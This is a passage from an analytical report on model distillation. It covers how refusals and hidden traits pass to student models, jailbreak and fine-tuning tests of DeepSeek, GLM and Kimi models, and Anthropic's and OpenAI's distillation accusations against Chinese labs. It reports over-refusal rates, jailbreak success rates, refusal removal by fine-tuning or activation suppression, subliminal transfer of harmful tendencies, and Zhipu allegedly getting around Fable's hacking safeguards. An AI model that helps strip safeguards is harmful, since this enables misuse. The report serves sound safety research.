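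Harmful answers did not increase to match the drop in refusals. In one part of the test, the models' rates of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 17.77% before distillation and from 0% to 7.61% after. On questions about violations of values, some models got worse and others got better. A model can answer a risky question safely without refusing, for instance by explaining why a stereotype is false, and reasoning training may have made some students better at this. The refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of harm on such questions, though it matters more when someone asks for help with a weapon.

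Results vary widely among individual students of R1. In the probe study, before any of the extra fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama student's final answers complied with 44% of 288 harmful requests. In early 2025, the research group FAR.AI found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama student refused almost all of the requests in StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests.

The two groups used different requests and graders, but the students' starting points probably matter too. DeepSeek built the larger student from a version of Llama that Meta had already trained to refuse, and the smaller one from a base model without that training. The 44% figure is good evidence that R1's examples failed to teach the smaller student to refuse reliably. But because that student rarely refused before distillation, the figure is poor evidence that distillation removes refusals.

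The refusals that a student does learn may also be shallow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that a model's reasoning trace affects whether it refuses. Fixing the trace made the outcome vary much less between attempts. In the 8-billion-parameter student, the outcome depended largely on the trace's first sentence, while in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refusal developed more gradually over the whole trace. The paper suggests distillation as one possible cause of this difference, because a student that learns by imitating traces may pick up the form of deliberation without all of its function. This remains a guess, since the comparison covers only two models, which differ in many other ways.

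### Teaching a student to refuse

A developer can also use distillation to add refusals. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on safe responses that other models had written to harmful requests. Attacks succeeded much less often after training on a thousand examples than on a hundred, and accuracy on reasoning tests stayed stable. The main drawback was over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, which peaked at 12% at the recommended learning rate. Mixing harmless requests into the training data limited over-refusal.

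*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on safety examples can reduce a model's reasoning ability. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the examples, which come from other sources, and the model's own way of writing. It proposes having the model rewrite the examples' reasoning traces and answers in its own style before training on them.

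*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports a worse result. The researchers trained students on a teacher's safe answers to jailbreaks in several languages. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The students became less safe, and all of them got worse at school mathematics. The paper's explanations are that nuanced discussions of sensitive subjects may weaken refusals even when every answer is acceptable, that narrow training can erase earlier learning, and that a student trained only on final refusals doesn't learn the principles behind them.

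These studies use different models, data and training settings, so they don't directly contradict each other. A developer evidently can't copy a safer model's refusals and assume they will work. But a thousand examples is trivial for a company that trains large models, so if a leading open-weight model lacks basic refusals, it is probably because its developer made little effort.

### Knowledge the teacher hides

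Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model. Unlearning is meant to remove it by training the model until it performs badly on a chosen subject. This usually suppresses the knowledge without erasing it, and a little retraining brings it back.

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that distillation can make unlearning harder to reverse. They trained a randomly initialized student to match the outputs of a model that had undergone unlearning. The student learned the abilities that the teacher displayed but not the ones it suppressed. When the researchers retrained both models on the removed subject, the student learned it much more slowly than the teacher did.

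Training a whole new student takes a lot of computing. A variant that needs less damages the unlearned model's parameters with random noise, then repairs them by distillation. More noise makes the removal more durable but requires more repair. On small language and arithmetic tasks, this method matched the durability of training from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computing and labels on only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

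On this evidence, a student does not automatically regain all the knowledge its teacher once had. A company could use the method to make its own open release more tamper-resistant. The evidence is less reassuring about unauthorised distillation, because a rival developer starts from a capable model of its own, which may already contain the dangerous knowledge. Kaunismaa and colleagues also found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) that harmless answers from a safeguarded model can still raise an open model's harmful capability.

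### Traits that pass unnoticed

Even if a distiller deletes every refusal from the data, some of the teacher's caution might still reach the student through the remaining text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that such hidden transfer is possible. The researchers prompted a model to prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies passed in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

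The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose that both start from the same parameters, and that extra training shifts the teacher's parameters by a small amount *d*. Let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into the resulting change in outputs on the distiller's questions. With a squared-error loss and a step size η, the student's first training step is approximately

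Δ = η *J*ᵀ*J* *d*

and its overlap with the teacher's shift is

Δ · *d* = η ‖*J* *d*‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's shift, whatever the questions are about. If the two models have different starting parameters, *d* doesn't correspond to any particular change in the student, and the result doesn't hold.

When a developer trains its own base model on answers from Claude or GPT, the model is unlikely to pick up the teacher's caution by accident, and equally unlikely to pick up its hidden flaws. The training data has to include explicit examples of safeguards for the student to learn them.

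### Released models as shipped

Tests of released models show how the models respond to someone trying to misuse them, but not whether distillation caused those responses. This is true even for models from Z.ai and Moonshot, which face accusations of distilling American models. Moonshot has denied doing so for Kimi K3.

NIST's CAISI and FAR.AI have published most of the relevant tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the American government's first comparison, from September 2025. CAISI followed it in July 2026 with *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* and, jointly with UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine,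 2026) examined Moonshot's latest model.

| Model | Tester | Direct harmful requests | Jailbreaks or agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | NIST | – | Complied with 94% under a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Struppek and colleagues | Refused 100% | Attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Refused most hacking requests | Refused most hacking requests under public jailbreaks, but none of 10 agent tasks |
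| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | – | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine | Complied with 0.3% | Complied with up to 99.4% under attack |

V4 Pro and K3.1 Pro give almost no harmful help to a person who stops at the first refusal, but a more persistent person needs little skill to get it. The three attacks on V4 Pro took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours. One had been public since the previous DeepSeek model and worked unchanged. V4 Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding during the attacks, though CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier in April.

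GLM-5.2 withstood public jailbreaks much better. CAISI tried 30 of them with 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and the most effective jailbreak tended to make the model's answers less detailed. But when CAISI asked it to work as an agent and build attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never refused, over as many as 300 turns per task. This work can also be legitimate security testing, and the task's wording didn't indicate criminal intent. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models did, but far more than the American ones.

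Kimi K3 behaved similarly in agent work. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

### Where the comparison with closed models is unfair

When CAISI tested safeguards as part of its GLM-5.2 evaluation, it ran the American closed models with their providers' filters on and the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no filter added. A low compliance rate for a closed model may therefore reflect its filters as much as its training. CAISI also ran DeepSeek from downloaded weights in 2025, rather than through the company's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

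This makes the figures a poor guide to which company trains its models to refuse better. The comparison is reasonable for assessing misuse, because a misuser also faces either a closed model with filters or an open one without them. The reverse problem arises when someone tests an open-weight model through a hosted service. Anzen Research warns that some refusal figures in its audit of Kimi K3 partly measure the provider's behaviour.

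In its capability tests, by contrast, CAISI used versions of the American models without the providers' filters, to find out the most they could do. The comparisons of hacking ability in those tests therefore don't measure whether a customer could get the same help.

Closed models also vary greatly in how hard they are to jailbreak. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that works reliably for chemical, biological and hacking requests. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost much less, and the estimates for the four models differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Someone seeking to misuse a model can therefore sometimes use a poorly protected closed model instead of a less capable open-weight one, although the provider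 can still ban the account.

### Resistance to retraining

None of these tests changed the models' parameters. CAISI notes that its results for GLM-5.2 are a lower bound on misuse, because someone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

In early 2025, FAR.AI fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 and three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on datasets of a few thousand examples, some of them harmful. Before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost every request in StrongREJECT, a benchmark that also grades how specific and convincing any harmful help is, and none scored above 6%. Afterwards, all four seldom refused and scored above 80%.

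The closed models did no better, but only because their owners sold fine-tuning as a service. FAR.AI thought a simple filter on the answers would have stopped its attacks on those models, but nobody can impose such a filter on a person running R1's student on their own computer. Even so, removing refusals can damage a model. One version of the student refused only 1.7% of requests, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers were noticeably worse.

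Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and so can directly suppressing the internal activity associated with refusal. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* tested both methods on Llama 3 models. After either one, the models mostly complied with dangerous chemistry requests that the original versions had tended to refuse.

### What open-weight developers have done

Among the leading open-weight developers, OpenAI has gone furthest in testing resistance to retraining. Its hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss measured risk, but did not show that the model resists tampering. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology from the model's pretraining data.

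DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot do not appear to have published any test of how well their models' refusals survive retraining. According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no safeguard benchmark results for GLM-5.2. If the alternatives a misuser would consider are Chinese open-weight models, those models' refusals make misuse only slightly harder.

Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen wrote for Reuters that only verified users would have access to the most sensitive hacking functions. One observer told them that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons.

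Verification works for a service that Z.ai runs itself, but it cannot restrict abilities that remain in weights anyone can download. Epoch AI's Firefox test showed that the published GLM-5.3 kept a good deal of hacking skill.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro's missing hacking data

Moonshot took a more substantial step two months later. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed hacking-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks, and tried to preserve general coding skill. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before, although the removal must have begun earlier.

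Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws, and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal raised the share of tasks that the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only a sixth of the improvement over K3. Much of hacking is reading code, finding errors and trying things until one works, and a developer who wants a good programming model has to keep those abilities. Hazardous biology is easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge.

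Data removal does have an advantage over refusals. FAR.AI's attacks on K3.1 Pro made it comply with nearly everything, but a jailbreak can't supply skills that the model never learned. Someone with the weights could still try to train the model in them. The 81% score is for the model as released, so it doesn't measure how much work that would take.

Nonetheless, at least one maker of Chinese open-weight models has given up performance on a commercially relevant skill as a precaution. Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro, in a way that is harder to reverse than refusal training.

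How much this hinders a misuser depends on which other models are available. Without the removal, the best of these open-weight models would have solved 90.5% of the tasks. With it, a misuser who cares only about this score can download DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which solves 85.7%. The best available score therefore falls by 4.8 percentage points, about half of the 9.5 points that Moonshot gave up. It would have fallen by the full 9.5 points only if DeepSeek had weakened its model too.

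## The DeepSeek dispute: what was alleged, denied and shown

DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model behind R1 was trained on web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Anthropic say that DeepSeek staff also collected answers directly from their models while disguising who was asking. Even if all of this is true, DeepSeek appears to have produced most of R1's skill at mathematics through reinforcement learning rather than from other models' answers.

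People who argue about the case often conflate three questions: whether DeepSeek used American models' outputs, whether it broke the providers' terms, and whether R1's ability came from those outputs. The answers can differ. A company that trains on ChatGPT conversations strangers posted online uses OpenAI's outputs without opening an account, while collecting answers through disguised accounts breaks the terms even if the company never trains on them.

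### A model that called itself ChatGPT

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and users soon noticed that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. According to Neowin, a technology news site, the AI researcher Lucas Beyer had V3 answer eight times, and it identified itself as ChatGPT five times and as DeepSeek-V3 three times. With only eight answers, the true rate for ChatGPT could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to nine-tenths.

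V3 could have learned to call itself ChatGPT without anyone at DeepSeek querying ChatGPT. People have posted many ChatGPT conversations online, and a model trained on them may learn that "ChatGPT" is the usual reply when someone asks a chatbot its name. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) attributes this kind of confusion to general training data that mentions popular services and other models. Google's Gemini-Pro has claimed to be Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, when users asked in Chinese.

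Misidentification is also common. *Just Ask* (2026), a study that extracted hidden instructions from 41 models, found that 11 named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four Anthropic and four DeepSeek, and some named more than one. The 11 included models from Mistral, ByteDance and the American non-profit AllenAI. *STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial prompts to make models misidentify themselves, found that most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A distiller would most want to copy these companies' models, but the companies are also among the most written about.

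How much a wrong name should change anyone's mind depends on how much more often it occurs after direct distillation than after exposure to web text alone:

odds after = odds before × P(wrong name | direct distillation) / P(wrong name | web text only)

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all models distilled from ChatGPT call themselves ChatGPT, and that a quarter of models exposed to its answers only on the web do so. Someone who had put the chance of direct distillation at 50% would raise it to 67% after seeing a model call itself ChatGPT. The true rates are unknown, and the two could be nearly equal, in which case the estimate would barely change.

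A correct name doesn't rule out distillation either. DeepSeek's fine-tuning data for R1 includes examples of what it calls "self-cognition", which a developer can use to teach a model its own name. A developer training a model on ChatGPT's answers could also delete every mention of ChatGPT from them first.

### The first inquiry

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1. Technology shares lost almost $1 trillion on one Monday that month. Two days later, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation.

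In the autumn of 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they thought might be linked to DeepSeek taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, and Microsoft told OpenAI. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said only that this could have broken OpenAI's terms or been an attempt to get around its limits on data collection.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation, as reported in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). In its public statement, OpenAI cited only "indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" but gave no details.

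If Microsoft identified these people correctly, DeepSeek had access to a large stock of OpenAI's answers before it released R1, but that doesn't show what it did with them. DeepSeek had at least one reason besides training to query OpenAI's models, since *DeepSeek-R1* describes using GPT-4 Turbo to judge answers in two standard benchmarks. Benchmarks would need far fewer answers than a large training set, so the number collected would help distinguish the two uses if OpenAI or Microsoft published it. V3's base model has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, so answers collected in autumn 2024 would more likely have gone into later stages of training.

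In April 2025, the US House Select Committee on China called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1. A year later, Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told the committee that independent reporting had corroborated the claim. Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, which favours stronger government action against distillation. He cites a Wall Street Journal article about OpenAI's own inquiry and a Fortune article about Sacks's remark. Both articles rely on the accusers as sources, so they add little independent support.

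Mahmood also treats V3's tendency to call itself ChatGPT as a sign of how much DeepSeek distilled. But V3 could have picked up the name from web text, and even if the name came from distillation, it wouldn't show how much took place.

### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek gave its fullest response during peer review. *Nature* published the reviewed R1 paper on 17 September 2025, along with the referees' exchanges with the company. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that in these exchanges, DeepSeek's researchers said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model was trained on web data and would have absorbed whatever AI-generated text was there.

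In the January 2026 revision of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek writes that it trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. It says some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have gained knowledge indirectly. It also says it did not intentionally include OpenAI's outputs in the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining.

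By its own account, DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs at least indirectly. How much they contributed is unclear, because "a significant number" of answers could be a tiny share of the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's pretraining data.

The paper also describes the cold-start data, a few thousand examples that DeepSeek used to begin training R1. The company sampled solutions from R1-Zero, its earlier model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek does not name that language model, but says V3 cleaned up the reasoning and summaries.

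Mahmood cites this paper for his claim that DeepSeek's researchers "likely used a few accounts to create a few thousand data samples" from American models. The paper mentions thousands of samples but attributes the reasoning in them to R1-Zero. Readers may reasonably doubt that account, but the paper is not evidence that the samples came from American models.

DeepSeek's denial also applies only to reasoning examples from OpenAI. About 200,000 of R1's fine-tuning examples covered writing, factual questions and other subjects, and came from the process DeepSeek had used for V3. The denial does not rule out that some of these examples contained OpenAI's text, or that DeepSeek used another company's model.

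Outsiders can't easily check the data. In the revised paper, DeepSeek promises to release the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data but gives "xxx" in place of the web address. It also says it attached the data for the review. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature*'s reporter that the rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, said he could not be completely sure that R1 was not trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought, based on other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work, that DeepSeek's method probably did not need them.

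### Where R1's reasoning came from

R1-Zero is the best evidence against the claim that R1's reasoning ability came from OpenAI's models, because it reached 77.9% on AIME 2024 without any worked examples. Simple programs scored its answers, so DeepSeek did not need a stronger model to grade them either.

R1 came out of a longer process, and the table gives percentages at each stage. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to general requests over a reference model's.

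| Model | How DeepSeek trained it | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on cold-start data | 59.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
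| R1 | Dev3 plus a second round of reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 |

A few thousand cold-start examples raised the base model's AIME score sharply, to 59.0%, which fits the finding in *s1* that a small number of reasoning traces can be enough. If those examples had come from o1, they would have been a very effective shortcut. But DeepSeek already had R1-Zero, which scored much higher than Dev1, and the final R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME.

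R1's later training improved its responses to general requests far more, raising its AlpacaEval score from 24.7% to 87.6%, and also helped with programming. OpenAI's answers could have contributed more in these areas, but the early allegations were mostly about reasoning, the ability that had made R1 famous.

Few American models were good enough at mathematics for DeepSeek to have built R1's ability by training on their outputs. In DeepSeek's tests, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the AIME problems and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 16.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%, but OpenAI did not show customers its full reasoning traces. DeepSeek writes that it had trouble accessing the December 2024 version of o1 from mainland China and took that model's scores from official reports. DeepSeek could still have used reconstructed traces or an earlier version of o1, but these obstacles make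 large-scale copying of o1's reasoning less plausible.

R1-Zero's base model may still have been trained on OpenAI's answers from the web. DeepSeek says that pretraining exposed the base model to many reasoning traces, which helped it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Given the July 2024 cutoff, any OpenAI answers among those traces would mostly have come from models older than o1, which was released that September.

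Qwen2-Math-7B was released before o1, so DeepSeek's experiment with it answers this objection for reasoning models' traces, but not for older chatbots' answers. Memorised test answers don't explain the model's improvement, because DeepSeek's version also scored 18.1% on AIME 2025, which was held after the base model's release. The version fine-tuned by Qwen's developers scored 4.6%.

Anyone can download R1-Zero and R1 and check their scores, but the account of how the models reached those scores comes from DeepSeek. The replications that Tunstall mentioned make it more believable that DeepSeek's published method was enough to reach them, though they cannot prove what DeepSeek did.

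### The accusations of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work by extracting outputs to train R1's successor. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Chinese Rival DeepSeek Distilled US AI Models*, a republished Bloomberg article, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers, which hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said that the employees had written code to collect answers automatically, and it described networks of unauthorised resellers.

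According to Mahmood, the memo reported that distillers had begun using OpenAI's models to filter training data and simulate human feedback, in addition to collecting the models' answers. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, and OpenAI declined to discuss the memo.

These claims are more specific than those OpenAI made in 2025, and OpenAI is well placed to know who used its service. But the reported evidence still concerns access. Bloomberg's article doesn't include the number of requests or any measure of how much any DeepSeek model improved. OpenAI also has a commercial interest, since DeepSeek gives away models that compete with OpenAI's paid ones.

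Anthropic published its accusation on 23 February. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total it attributed to three Chinese companies. The accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic says that request metadata led to specific DeepSeek researchers. It describes three uses:

- **Reasoning data.** Some prompts had Claude reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, which might differ from the reasoning it had actually used.
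- **Grading.** Others had Claude score answers against a rubric, so that it could serve as the source of rewards in reinforcement learning.
- **Politically sensitive replies.** DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks the purpose was probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

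Rewording political answers would do little for a model's capability. Having a strong outside model grade answers might do more, because it could help with a weakness that DeepSeek has admitted. R1's training relied on tasks with answers that a program could check, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes reliable scoring of tasks such as writing as an open problem.

### What 150,000 exchanges could do

Anthropic's count is easier to interpret when compared with the amounts of data DeepSeek used for R1 and R1-Zero. In the table, the number of scored answers is R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps times 512 answers per step, and the number of judgments is 66,000 pairs of answers times four comparisons each.

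| Data in DeepSeek's own work | Amount | 150,000 exchanges as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples for R1 and its distilled students | 804,745 | 19% |
| Answers scored while training R1-Zero | about 5.3 million | 3% |
| Judgments behind R1's scoring model for helpfulness | 264,000 | 57% |
| Labelled examples behind R1's scoring model for safety | 106,000 | 142% |

If every exchange had produced one usable example, DeepSeek would have had about a fifth of the dataset it used for its distilled models. That is a modest gain, because the company could create the whole dataset with its own model for about $10,000 in computing. But the examples would still number 150 times those in *s1*'s final training set, so they could matter a lot if they were well chosen.

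If Claude had to grade every answer in a long reinforcement learning run, 150,000 exchanges would cover only a small part of it. DeepSeek could use them more efficiently by training its own scoring model on Claude's grades, and they would be a substantial dataset for that purpose.

Anthropic does not say how many exchanges served each of the three uses, so these comparisons do not show how much data DeepSeek had for any one of them. Some answers would also have been unusable. But the count covers only activity that Anthropic detected on its own service and could attribute to DeepSeek, so the true number may be higher.

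Anthropic gives no dates for the exchanges and doesn't name any DeepSeek model trained on them, so the exchanges can't support the claim that R1 came from Claude. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says the February disclosures make clear that engineering alone did not produce Chinese companies' apparent efficiency, but it concedes that how much any one campaign improved capability is hard to measure from outside.

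### Whether DeepSeek broke the providers' terms

The case that DeepSeek broke access rules is stronger than the case that it gained much from doing so. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so if its attribution is right, DeepSeek's researchers were breaking its rules whatever they did with the answers. OpenAI's description of disguised access routes also suggests a breach, because an authorised customer would have little reason to hide.

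However, both companies are reporting on their own logs. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions and lists the kinds of indicators it used, but its announcement does not include the underlying records. DeepSeek's statement to *Nature*'s referees came five months before the accusations and concerned how R1 learned to reason, so it does not address whether anyone at the company had used disguised accounts.

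The evidence about 2024 is weaker. Microsoft's researchers suspected a link to DeepSeek, and Bloomberg's sources described a possible breach. The House committee made a stronger claim by using the word "unlawful", but breaking a company's terms is not necessarily a crime. The ChatGPT answers in DeepSeek's web data are a separate issue, because DeepSeek could have collected those pages without using OpenAI's service.

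### DeepSeek's newer models

When OpenAI sent its memo, DeepSeek had released only minor upgrades since R1. It had released V4 Pro by April 2026 and now also offers V4.1-Flash. If DeepSeek was collecting outputs for R1's successor, as OpenAI alleged, any effect is more likely to appear in these newer models than in R1.

Just Security reports that a senior American official gave another explanation for DeepSeek's progress in February 2026, saying the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest at the time. More computing power would let DeepSeek do more of its own reinforcement learning, and would make it easier to train on any outputs it had collected. The two accusations could both be true, which would make it harder to tell how much of V4 Pro's ability came from distillation and how much from the chips. Separating the two effects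 would require a new equivalent of R1-Zero, trained from the same base as V4 Pro but without any outputs from American models.

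## Company logs and official accusations after DeepSeek

Since February 2026, Anthropic has accused seven Chinese companies of unauthorised distillation, and the American government has accused an eighth. The accusations are specific enough to make it likely that several of these companies collected Claude's answers on a very large scale. There is much less public evidence about how far those answers improved any particular model.

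### Anthropic's counts

In the February announcement that named DeepSeek, Anthropic also attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot and more than 13 million to MiniMax, another Chinese developer. Moonshot's requests covered agent work, coding, data analysis and computer vision, and some later ones were attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use.

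Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers switch quickly too, so this is weak evidence by itself. It is stronger because Anthropic also found that the timing of the traffic matched MiniMax's public product plans.

In a letter of 10 June to the two leading members of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters or to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Tian Feng, a former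 dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) has much higher figures and adds Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime to the list of accused companies. The last column of the table shows each count divided by the length of the period.

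| Company | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Not given (announced February 2026) | Over 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | Not given (announced February 2026) | Over 13 million | – |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
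| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

The counts are minimums and are hard to compare. The two Alibaba figures overlap in May and early June, so adding them could count some activity twice. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's for the summer, but it covers two weeks rather than three months. Anthropic may have reported an unusually busy two weeks, so the daily average is a poor guide to the rest of the year. DeepSeek's July count is 80 times its February count, but it comes far too late to be relevant to R1.

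The American think tank SCSP gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges in its October 2026 summary, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from only the February and June disclosures. SCSP warns that the figures are a provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

Almost all the public numbers come from Anthropic because other providers have published less. In February, Google reported an attempt to extract Gemini's reasoning, which involved 100,000 queries according to Lawfare.

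### Claude's answers under another name

Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of much the same. It says Xiaomi answered customers with its own models but later ran the saved conversations through Claude to produce training data.

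If this is right, the counts for Moonshot and DeepSeek include answers that went to customers and may never have been used for training. People who tried Kimi through Moonshot's own service may also, if so, have sometimes been judging Claude's answers. Tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem because a model running on the tester's computers can't forward requests to Anthropic.

### Zhipu and hacking skill

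The accusation against Zhipu is the most relevant to open-weight safeguards because it involves a dangerous skill and a model that anyone can now download. Anthropic says Zhipu's researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into practice hacking challenges before the company released GLM 5.3. According to Anthropic, they then collected solutions from the top model of another American company, which it doesn't name, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

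Zhipu had first tried Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. According to Anthropic, the attempt failed because of Fable's safeguards against hacking requests, and Zhipu's employees switched to the other two models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Anthropic has an interest in saying this about its own product, but a safeguard meant for hackers could plausibly also hinder a distiller who wants examples of hacking. The distiller can then look for a less protected teacher, much as someone who wants to misuse a model can look for a less protected one.

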